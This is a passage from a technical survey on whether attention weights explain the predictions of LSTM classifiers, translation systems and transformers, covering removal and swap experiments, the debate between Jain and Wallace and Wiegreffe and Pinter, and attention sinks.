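A conicity near 1 means that the states all point in nearly the same direction. Ordinary LSTMs had an average conicity of 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions in the same space. Conicity this high makes it likely that many different sets of attention weights would lead to the same prediction. It does not guarantee this, because vectors that share a large common part can still differ in the small part that determines the class.

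Mohankumar and colleagues reduced the similarity in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state the part that points along the mean of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM leaves the network unchanged and adds conicity to the training loss to encourage distinct states. On IMDB, the Diversity LSTM lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell most on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2% with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.3% with the Orthogonal LSTM.

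They then ran the ranked removal test. On several datasets, ordinary LSTMs kept their decisions until a large fraction of the hidden states had been removed, as in the earlier experiments. Both modified versions changed their decisions much sooner when hidden states were removed in order of attention.

Paraphrase detection and question answering were exceptions. In paraphrase detection, flips still came late, which Mohankumar and colleagues attribute to the need to consider the whole sentence. In question answering, the ordinary LSTM already flipped early, because it attended to the words of the answer and could not produce the answer without them. Its conicity on the simplest question-answering task (0.56) was about the same as on paraphrase detection (0.59), so high similarity between hidden states does not always make attention a poor guide.

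The comparison included only attention order and random order, so it does not show whether gradient order would still outperform attention order in the modified models. Attention agreed better with gradients in those models. On Amazon reviews, the average correlation between attention weights and the gradients for the input words rose from 0.43 to 0.77 with the Diversity LSTM, although on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

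The modified training also changed which words received attention. On Yelp, where punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens, the ordinary LSTM gave punctuation 28.6% of its attention and the Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1%. If the state at a full stop contains a summary of the whole review, as Mohankumar and colleagues suggest, attending to it is a reasonable way to classify the review but a poor way to show a reader which words mattered.

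Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured what the state at each position contributes. Their classifiers have a linear readout, so each position again has its own class score, which is the output the model would produce if all its attention were on that position. In a binary task, a neutral word should give a probability near 0.5. But in an ordinary bidirectional LSTM trained on news articles, the average position alone gave a probability of 0.887 for the model's prediction. When nearly every position alone supports the same answer, removing the most attended one leaves many others that produce it. Tutek and Šnajder call this spread "lateral information leakage". It was weaker on some longer texts, with averages of 0.625 for film reviews and 0.568 for hospital records.

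To reduce it, they kept each hidden state closer to the word at its own position. One method, called tying, adds a training penalty on the squared distance between the hidden state $h_t$ and the word's embedding $e_t$. Another trains the encoder to predict masked words as well as the class. Tying lowered the average probability on news articles from 0.887 to 0.615, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 95.9 to 95.0.

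They shuffled the trained attention weights between positions instead of running the ranked removal test. On film reviews, this lowered the F1 score by 13.4 points in the ordinary model and by 43.3 points in the tied model, so the tied model depends much more on which positions receive attention. That makes attention more informative about the model, but it does not prove that the highest weights fall on the words that drove the decision.

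In a preliminary experiment, shuffling affected the ordinary model less as the encoder got deeper. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review sentences, shuffling lowered the score by 5.0 points with one LSTM layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. The benefit of the new training methods also shrank in some tasks as layers were added. Tutek and Šnajder advise caution with these results, but the results fit the idea that more mixing makes the final attention weights matter less.

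### Deleting words from the input

The redesigned models show that less mixing makes attention weights matter more to the output. Those weights still may not identify important words, because each weight applies to a hidden state rather than to the word a reader sees. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ranked words by attention or by a gradient-based order, as Serrano and Smith had done, but then deleted the words from the input and reran the whole model.

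The experiments used five datasets, two ways of computing attention scores, and five encoders. The encoders were two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), a convolutional network (CNN), a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word separately, and BERT with an extra attention layer on top.

They also proposed a change to the classifiers called task scaling, or TaSc. It multiplies each term in the attention average by a learned score $s$ that depends only on the word $x_i$ and not on its context:

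$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i$$

Lin-TaSc, the simplest version, learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and adds up the result to get $s$. Predictive performance stayed about the same.

The table gives the average fraction of words that Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete before the decision flipped. "Product" means gradient times attention weight.

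| Encoder | Attention order, original | Product order, original | Attention order, Lin-TaSc | Product order, Lin-TaSc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| GRU | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| MLP | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The encoder effect also appears in the original models under a different intervention. Decisions flipped latest with BERT and the recurrent encoders, which mix information across tokens the most, and earliest with the MLP, which doesn't mix it at all.

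Deleting a word also deletes the copies of its information in the hidden states, so those copies can't fully explain why decisions flipped so late here. Attention must also be giving low ranks to words that the evidence came from. Chrysostomou and Aletras also ranked words by integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Averaged over their datasets and both types of attention, the original LSTM's decisions flipped after about 33% of the words were removed in this order, compared with 56% in attention order, so there were smaller decisive sets of words that attention did not rank first.

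TaSc helped the gradient-based orders much more than attention order. With Lin-TaSc, the share of words needed for the LSTM fell from 44% to 20% in product order and from 56% to 48% in attention order. For the CNN and the MLP, attention order became slightly worse. Deleting only the most attended word flipped fewer decisions with every encoder except BERT (for the CNN, 6.2%, down from 9.3%).

The formula suggests why rankings that use the gradient benefit from the new score, while ranking by attention alone does not. TaSc effectively weights each hidden state by $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$, so $\alpha_i$ is only part of the weight, but the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes $s_{x_i}$. Although the paper's title refers to "attention-based explanations", the gains are mainly for explanations that combine attention with a gradient.

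TaSc may also have made the models' decisions easier to flip. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that rankings that don't use attention, including integrated gradients, usually needed fewer deletions on the TaSc models too. Needing fewer deletions can therefore mean a better ranking, a less stable decision, or both. The same problem affects the comparison between encoders and the results for the Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs. Comparing two rankings on the same trained model avoids this problem, so the 1.6-to-1 result from the earlier experiments is more reliable than any comparison between models.

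### Limits of the classifier experiments

Serrano and Smith say that perhaps the most important limitation of their work is that they tested only text classification. With five or ten classes, it usually takes a substantial change to flip a classifier's decision, so they could use flips to judge importance. A language model or translation system chooses from a much larger set of outputs, so almost any intervention might change its top choice. Applying the test to these systems would require a different threshold for what counts as an important change.

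They also tested only one type of attention, at the last attention layer. They did not test the scaled dot-product attention of transformers, layers with several heads, or self-attention, in which one layer produces a new vector for every position. Lower layers might also behave differently. Chrysostomou and Aletras extended the experiments to dot-product scores and to BERT, but they ranked words by the single attention layer they had added on top and left BERT's own attention layers to future work.

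## Swapping in different attention weights in classifiers and translation systems

A swap test replaces the whole set of attention weights, whereas a removal test takes away only one or a few. The experimenter runs a trained model on a text, keeps the vector at every position, and substitutes new weights before the model computes its weighted average. The new weights may be uniform (equal at every position), permuted (the old weights reassigned to positions at random), or adversarial (chosen by a search to differ as much as possible from the old weights while leaving the output almost unchanged).

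Swapping in different attention weights can easily leave a model's output unchanged. The earlier classifier, for example, has three tokens with class scores of +2, +1 and −1, and its weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a final score of 1.4. Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 also give 1.4, although the second token is now the most attended. The score therefore does not determine the weights. The classifier still depends on them, because putting all the weight on the third token would give −1 and flip the decision.

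If a model's output stays the same after its attention weights are swapped, the original weights are not the only ones that can produce that output. Showing that the model doesn't use its weights would require evidence that almost any weights give the same output. Permuted weights come closer to providing that evidence than adversarial ones do, because they are drawn at random rather than selected to preserve the output.

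### Attention compared with leave-one-out effects

Before swapping any attention weights, Jain and Wallace compared them with leave-one-out effects in models they trained on seven classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each test text, they ranked the words by each measure and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

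With a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.30 for one class and 0.31 for the other. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 means that the more attended word has the larger effect in 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On other datasets, the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, with the lowest for one class in a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts.

Agreement with gradients was similar for the LSTM (0.37 on IMDB) but much higher for a simpler encoder that transforms each word separately (0.65 and 0.66). Across all the datasets, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simple encoder. Part of this gap is built into the calculation. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If $o$ is the weighted average and the vector $h_t$ depends only on the word $x_t$, then

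$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

and the attention weight is itself a factor of the gradient. In an LSTM, every vector can depend on every word, so the gradient becomes a sum over positions:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

Because a recurrent encoder mixes information across positions, a word that receives little attention can have a large gradient through other positions. The same mixing delayed decision flips in Serrano and Smith's recurrent classifiers. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out effects was also higher for the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

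Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the nearly arbitrary ranking of these words could pull τ towards zero. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects. Those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out effects, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI as the only exception. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words, which τ over a whole text would not reveal. Wiegreffe and Pinter, their main critics, found this part of the work convincing and objected to the swaps.

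### Permuted and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace next permuted each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small for many texts, even where one word had held a large share of the attention. A clear exception was the task of predicting whether a hospital discharge summary carries a diabetes code. When the model predicted diabetes, permuting the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words indicate diabetes very reliably, and the predicted probability drops when the model stops attending to them.

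They then searched for adversarial weights. For a single alternative $\alpha'$, the search solves

$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JS}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, TV is total variation distance, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice they looked for several alternatives at once and also rewarded differences between them. The search often found weights close to the maximum divergence of 0.69, which means almost no overlap with the originals. High weights on a single word made such alternatives only slightly harder to find. Diabetes was again an exception, for texts that contained evidence of the disease.

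In the film review mentioned earlier, which contains the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was". The model gave the review a clearly negative score of 0.01 with both sets of weights. Randomly permuting the weights changed this score by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

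But the model may still have needed information from "waste" to make its prediction. The encoder reads the review in both directions, so its vector at "was" may contain that information, and both sets of weights may draw on the same evidence. The heatmap would then still be a poor guide to which words matter, which is Jain and Wallace's main complaint, but for a different reason.

The tolerance of 0.01 is also less strict than it looks when a model is nearly certain. For a review with a score of 0.01, any new score from 0 to 0.02 counts as unchanged. That range covers every logit below about −3.9, so attention weights that make the model far more certain also pass. At a score of 0.5, the same tolerance allows the logit to move by only 0.04 in either direction. Some of the outputs counted as unchanged may therefore involve large changes in the logit.

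### Objections to weights that the model did not choose

Wiegreffe and Pinter make two objections. The first is that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace cut this connection when they insert their own weights. They also search for alternative weights separately for each text, so they never show that one set of parameters could produce all of them.

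The second objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces their weighted vectors to one number. With 178 weights free to vary and only one output to match, it would be surprising if no other weights gave the same output. Tutek and Šnajder observe that redistributing attention over the same words yields infinitely many alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights often select another occurrence of the right word. For instance, when the text reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is where Sandra is, either occurrence of "garden" supplies the answer.

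Other researchers have developed the first objection. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) points out that nobody would rely on weights that the model never produces. It instead trains models to attend less to a chosen set of words, so that the models' own weights could mislead an auditor. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adds that there may be no input for which the model would produce the swapped weights.

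These points refute the claim that an adversarial heatmap explains the prediction as well as the original does. They are weaker against the claim that the output did not depend on the exact weights. An output that stays the same under strange weights evidently did not need the original ones, although a change in output may be due only to the strangeness of the new weights. Jain and Wallace accept that the attention module might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

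### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests of their own and ran them on six of the binary classification tasks, with the same LSTM design.

They first trained models whose attention was fixed to uniform weights. They argue that if these models do as well as ordinary ones, the task doesn't need attention and can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the two news datasets, the F1 score hardly fell (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped both from the later tests. The loss was also small on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST (0.831 to 0.822), which they kept as a borderline case. It was larger on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879), anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

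However, a model trained with uniform attention weights can learn to do without attention, whereas an ordinary model isn't trained to. This test can therefore show that attention brings little benefit on a dataset, but it can't show that an ordinary model makes no use of its attention weights on that dataset.

In their second test, they trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. On SST the weights varied surprisingly little, so Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights were unusual there. For summaries without a diabetes code, ordinary retraining produced quite different weights, which makes the adversarial results less impressive. Those summaries contain no words that indicate diabetes, so there may be no reason for the model to attend to one word over another.

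In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, and made it combine the words using weights from another source. If the LSTM gives more weight to useful words, its weights should help this network too. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
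| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network does better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. The gain is under one point on SST but large on diabetes. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. The test measures whether the weights help a different network find correct labels, and the LSTM's own predictions could depend on something else. The LSTM also processes the whole text before setting the weights, so they may carry information about context that the simple network lacks.

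The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. The training loss for each text is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TV}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model, $a$ is the adversary, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The adversary has to imitate the original's outputs while attending differently, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on attending differently. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this produces one set of parameters that generates all of the weights.

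On every dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary whose attention differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4, with an F1 score close to the original's. At higher divergences, the results varied by dataset. An adversary on IMDB still scored 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615, while on diabetes the score fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. When $\lambda$ was zero, so that the loss ignored attention, the imitating models had divergences of only 0.04 to 0.10, which suggests that training tends to arrive at similar weights unless something pushes it toward different ones.

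Jain and Wallace's separate searches changed attention more than the trained adversaries did for the same change in the outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore say the earlier work considerably exaggerates how easily attention can change, though they accept that most of their own curves support the claim that it can change. "Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP" later summarised Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment as showing that large changes in attention always reduce performance, but the IMDB results contradict this.

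On three of the four datasets, the simple network performed poorly when guided by the adversarial weights. On SST and IMDB it did worse than with uniform weights, so the adversarial weights must have directed it away from useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the ordinary weights capture something that the adversarial ones do not. They attribute the exception, Anemia, to its high proportion of positive cases, the small number of words that indicate the condition, and an adversary that differed less from the original than on the other datasets.

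But attention weights that work poorly in another network can still correctly describe their own model. The adversary has its own encoder, which may place information at unexpected positions that the adversary then attends to. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) provides some evidence for this. Wen and colleagues sorted each text's hidden states by attention weight and estimated, for each rank, the mutual information between the states at that rank and the model's output (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). They then compared the ordering by attention weight with the ordering by mutual information, using a version of τ that counts the highest weights more.

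With an LSTM and the type of attention used in these experiments, the weighted τ averaged 0.92. In adversaries trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, it fell by no more than 0.09 on any of seven datasets. The adversaries therefore still gave the most weight to the hidden states that held the most information about their own outputs. These are averages over many texts, so they could hide individual texts in which attention favors less informative hidden states. Wen and colleagues also state that they tested hidden states, not input words, so the result doesn't show whether the highlighted words mattered to the output, which is what a reader of a heatmap usually wants to know.

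Jain and Wallace show that the output of a recurrent classifier often fails to determine its attention weights, and that these weights agree only weakly with the effects of removing words. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that learned weights contain information about which words are useful. Neither result shows how often the most attended word drove an individual prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that adversarial models should make people cautious about seeking the one true explanation in attention. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) caution against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and recommend testing each task and model separately.

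### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Most of the disputed results came from classifying single texts. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, swapped attention weights on a wider range of tasks. They used uniform weights either throughout training and testing or only when testing a normally trained model, and they also permuted the learned weights at test time. The table shows some of their results for recurrent models. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for translation, which is scored in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The last three columns give the change from the score with learned weights.

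| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform, training and testing | Uniform, testing only | Permuted, testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB (reviews) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN (questions on articles) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

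Permuting the weights did little harm in the tasks with one text and severe harm in the others. The two uniform columns also confirm that a model can use attention that its task doesn't require. On IMDB, a model trained with uniform weights lost 0.8 points, while a normally trained model lost 6.3 when its weights were replaced with uniform ones. On AG News both losses were below one point, so the normally trained model hardly seems to need its learned weights there.

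Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing attention over one text to a gate, a unit that scales each vector by a number computed from that vector. They conclude that such weights are not really attention and do not reflect the model's reasoning. The comparison is reasonable, although softmax weights, unlike independent gates, must add up to a fixed total. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a gate can affect a decision by letting some vectors through and holding others back, and the loss of 5 to 8 points on reviews shows that these gates sometimes do.

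A simpler explanation for the size of the contrast is the architecture of the two-text models. In the SNLI model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the vectors from one sentence, the premise. The other sentence, the hypothesis, influences the answer only by helping to set the weights, so uniform weights remove that influence completely. Accuracy falls to 33.9%, about chance for three classes. In a task with one text, the weights and the vectors come from the same words, so the encoder can put into the vectors whatever the weights would otherwise convey.

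The SNLI result thus shows that the model needs the information in the weights, but not that the most attended premise word is the reason for the answer. Jain and Wallace found very different weights that preserved the output for many texts in every dataset, including SNLI. The two findings are compatible because a random permutation usually destroys the information from the hypothesis, while a search can look for the few alternatives that preserve the answer. Vashishth and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's comparison between removing the most attended item and removing a random one. The difference in effect was small in tasks with one text, even when the two items had very different weights, and substantial in the other tasks.

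Annotators also judged whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction, in 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with permuted weights. On IMDB, they found the words relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights but only 12% with permuted weights. The model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly after permutation, down from 91%. On bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks, permutation reduced correct answers from 98% to 24%. The IMDB model can therefore produce a plausible heatmap even though it classifies most reviews correctly without those weights.

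When Vashishth and colleagues permuted the attention weights in successive layers of BERT, performance fell substantially, even in single-text classification. They attribute this to self-attention, in which each position has its own query, so the weights depend on two tokens and no longer act as a simple gate. Damage can also build up over several layers, whereas a recurrent classifier has only one attention layer to disturb. In a translation transformer, performance fell most when they permuted the weights in the first decoder layer or in the attention from the decoder to the source text.

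*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention weights in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with weights that stay the same for every input, which had much less effect than randomly permuting them. Replacing all of the attention lowered performance by 8% on average and never by more than 20%, and replacing half rarely caused a major drop. Much of the difference may arise because constant weights can preserve regular patterns, such as attending to a neighbouring position, that a random permutation destroys. This suggests that these transformers depend more on regular attention patterns than on weights tailored to each text.

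### Translating one word at a time

Translation systems choose each word from a large vocabulary, so changing the attention weights alters their output more easily than a classifier's. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested a German-to-English LSTM system with a vocabulary of 50,000. They changed the weights for one output word at a time and kept the rest of the translation fixed, so errors could not accumulate.

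In one example, the system translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar". It still produced "accessible" when the experimenters gave "verfügbar" no attention and "alle" ("everyone") the most. To find out how common this is, they counted how often the system produced the same word under each intervention. They counted content words separately from function words, which included "the", "is", punctuation and the token that ends a sentence. Function words made up 68% of the output.

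| Attention over the source sentence | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Top weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Only the top position kept | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |
| Only the final source position | 20% | 2% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |

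Moradi and colleagues removed the largest attention weight by setting its score to minus infinity, which rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. They found that 68% of function words and 21% of content words in the output stayed the same under at least one set of weights that contradicted the original heatmap. They conclude that attention weights cannot reliably explain the system's choices, and they note that trying more sets of weights would reveal more unchanged words.

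For content words, however, the most attended source position mattered far more than all the others combined. Removing it changed 85% of these words, while removing every other position changed only 17%. This comparison is more direct evidence about the most attended position than the number of words left unchanged when the weights are permuted, because it tests whether that position is needed and whether it is enough. It still tests the encoder's vector at that position, which can include information from neighbouring words.

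Function words depend less on the top position, probably because the preceding English words make many of them predictable. After "a lot", for example, "of" is likely regardless of the German source. The same may be true of content words in common phrases. The content words that most often stayed the same included "bit" (88% of cases stayed the same under at least one of the three contradictory sets of weights), "course" (87%) and "states" (73%).

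In 94% of cases, the system still produced the end-of-sentence token under at least one of these three swaps. Moradi and colleagues link this to an earlier finding that certain hidden units in translation systems track length, and they advise against using attention to explain why a system stops too early. Their advice is sensible, but producing the token still required some input from the attention layer. The system produced it in 99% of cases when the decoder read only the final source position, and never when all the weights were zero. The zero vector is unlike anything the decoder received in training, so the second result may partly reflect a general breakdown.

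Commas were the only words that survived when all the weights were zero. Moradi and colleagues infer that the decoder's own language model can predict commas without attention, but their counts suggest another explanation. The system produced about 95,000 function words, of which 9%, or roughly 8,500, survived. Its translations contained 8,582 commas in total, so nearly every comma must have survived, compared with 85% under the milder swaps. This would happen if the decoder simply produced a comma whenever it received a vector of zeros, in which case the commas survived because they matched the model's default response.

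### Training a system to depend on its attention weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, used these interventions to score the faithfulness of a system's attention. The score is the share of output words that change under each of three interventions: removing the top weight, making the weights uniform, and permuting them (several times, until the word changes or the attempts run out). The German-to-English system scored 76% on content words and 32% on function words, and a Czech-to-English system scored 78% and 33%. By part of speech, German-to-English scores were highest for numbers (84%) and lowest for particles (13%).

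They then trained the systems to score higher. Starting from a normally trained system, they added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \alpha')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the word the system outputs with its own weights, and $\alpha'$ is a contradictory set of weights. Lowering the loss lowers the probability of that word under those weights. The full method combines all three kinds of contradictory weights and limits how much any one word can lower the loss.

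| System | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 76% | 89% | 32% | 86% |
| Czech to English | 78% | 89% | 33% | 82% |

Translation quality, measured by average BLEU score over three training runs, was 25.21 for German and 20.4 for Czech with the new term, compared with 24.85 and 19.68 for baselines that had also received extra training. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the term stops the decoder from relying too heavily on the English words it has already produced. In one example, the baseline translated the German for "it's all here" as "it's all right", a common English phrase, while the system trained with the new term translated it correctly.

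The gains carried over between interventions, which is stronger evidence than a system improving on the test it trained for. A system trained only against permuted weights changed 97% of its function words under uniform weights, up from 48%, so it had not merely learned to respond to one kind of swap. Making attention more concentrated did not have this effect. A separate penalty cut the spread of the weights by about half, but the German system's scores barely moved and the Czech system's score on content words fell from 78% to 73%. A heatmap can therefore look sharper without the output depending on it more.

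Even the higher scores do not prove that the most attended word is the right explanation. The new loss rewards a system for changing its answer whenever its weights change, so a system could reduce the loss by becoming sensitive to unfamiliar weights in general. Removing a position with a low weight would help to detect this, since a faithful system should usually keep its answer, but none of the three interventions does so. Moradi and colleagues also tested only systems with a single attention head. They expect larger models to do worse on such tests, because a stronger decoder can predict more words without the source, and they note that the many heads of a transformer may differ in how faithful they are.

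## Removing the most attended tokens from large transformers

In a large language model, the most attended token is often the first one. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that, averaged over layers and heads, later positions gave the first position 71% of their attention in Llama-3.1-8B, 61% in Gemma-3-4B, 56% in SmolLM2-1.7B and 24% in Pythia-1.4B (8B means 8 billion parameters). Removing this token can ruin the model's predictions, even though few readers of a heatmap would call it important.

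### Why the first token says so little about the text

A causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself. Llama models start every text with the same token, so at each layer the vector at that position is the same for every text and can't hold information about the words that follow. But it is also the only position that every other position can attend to, which makes it a convenient place for a head to put attention it doesn't need elsewhere.

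This is the no-op explanation that Clark and colleagues proposed for BERT's separators. Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on a task that required it to update the vector at some positions and leave it unchanged, a no-op, at others. Every input began with the same token. After training, the head put 99.3% of its attention on this token at positions that needed no update, and 1.2% at the others. It had learned to avoid an update by attending to the opening token, whose value vector had a length of 0.06 after multiplication by the head's output matrix, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

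### Dropping the first tokens from memory

In a long text, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens (the cache) can outgrow the available memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that keeping only the most recent tokens, a simple remedy, fails once the first tokens leave the cache.

Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a book of about 65,000 tokens, using a cache that held 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A model that always gave ten tokens an equal chance, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. With only the 1,024 most recent tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, it was 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60. Their method, StreamingLLM,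 therefore keeps a few opening tokens in the cache permanently.

Dropping a token from the cache has the same effect as masking it for every later query, in every head and layer. Dropping the sink shifts its share of attention to the remaining tokens, which can greatly enlarge a head's output, as in the earlier example where it grew tenfold. The test with line breaks shows that the model needed something in the first four positions but hardly needed the original words. The high weights correctly identified tokens the model could not do without, but the tokens' meaning was not why it needed them.

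However, dropping a token removes both its value vector and the attention to it. Perplexity alone can't show how much of the damage came from each removal.

### Changing a sink's value or removing attention to it

Fesser and colleagues separated these two effects in small models before turning to large ones. They used the off-switch task and a second task in which a two-layer transformer must add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. The selected token changes from input to input, and in the trained model it received 93% of the attention in the first layer and 97% in the second.

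In each model, they replaced the sink's value vector while keeping all the attention weights, or set the attention to the sink to zero and rescaled the remaining weights. The table shows the mean squared error on each task. For the copying task, they intervened in the second layer.

| Intervention on the sink | Off-switch task | Copying task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
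| Value of the sink from another input | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Value of an ordinary token from another input | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| Attention removed, other weights rescaled | 0.14 | 2.27 |

In the off-switch task, setting the sink's value vector to zero made no difference, but removing attention to the sink raised the error nearly eightfold. Replacing the sink's value vector with an ordinary one raised the error about 27-fold, so the large attention weights could carry a strong signal but normally carried almost none. Swapping in the sink from another input could not change the output, because the opening token was always the same.

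In the copying task, the two swaps in the table raise the error by similar amounts, so Fesser and colleagues also compared the output with the correct answer for the other input's selected token. Swapping in that token's value reduced this error from 1.91 to 0.23, while swapping in an ordinary token's value raised it to 2.12. The sink in the second layer therefore carried the specific content that the model copied.

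In the first layer, setting the sink's value to zero did even more damage (an error of 4.37), but swapping in the other input's selected token brought the output hardly any closer to that input's answer (1.91 to 1.87). So removing a vector can do severe damage even when it doesn't supply the content that appears in the output.

Fesser and colleagues also swapped values between images in the pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final image-patch vectors changed. Empty sinks have values close to zero. Replacing such a value with a sink value from another image changed the vectors little, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted them.

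Even for sinks with value vectors of ordinary length, replacing the value with one from another image again caused a much smaller change than doing the same for an ordinary token. So in the heads tested, these sinks mostly added a similar vector to every image, much as the opening token did for every scene in Zheng and colleagues' robot-control model.

Sinks also appeared only in certain heads. In the vision transformer DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads never had one. The most attended token also often changed with depth, from the classification token in early layers to image patches in later ones. Averaging over heads and layers can therefore hide which token each head depends on.

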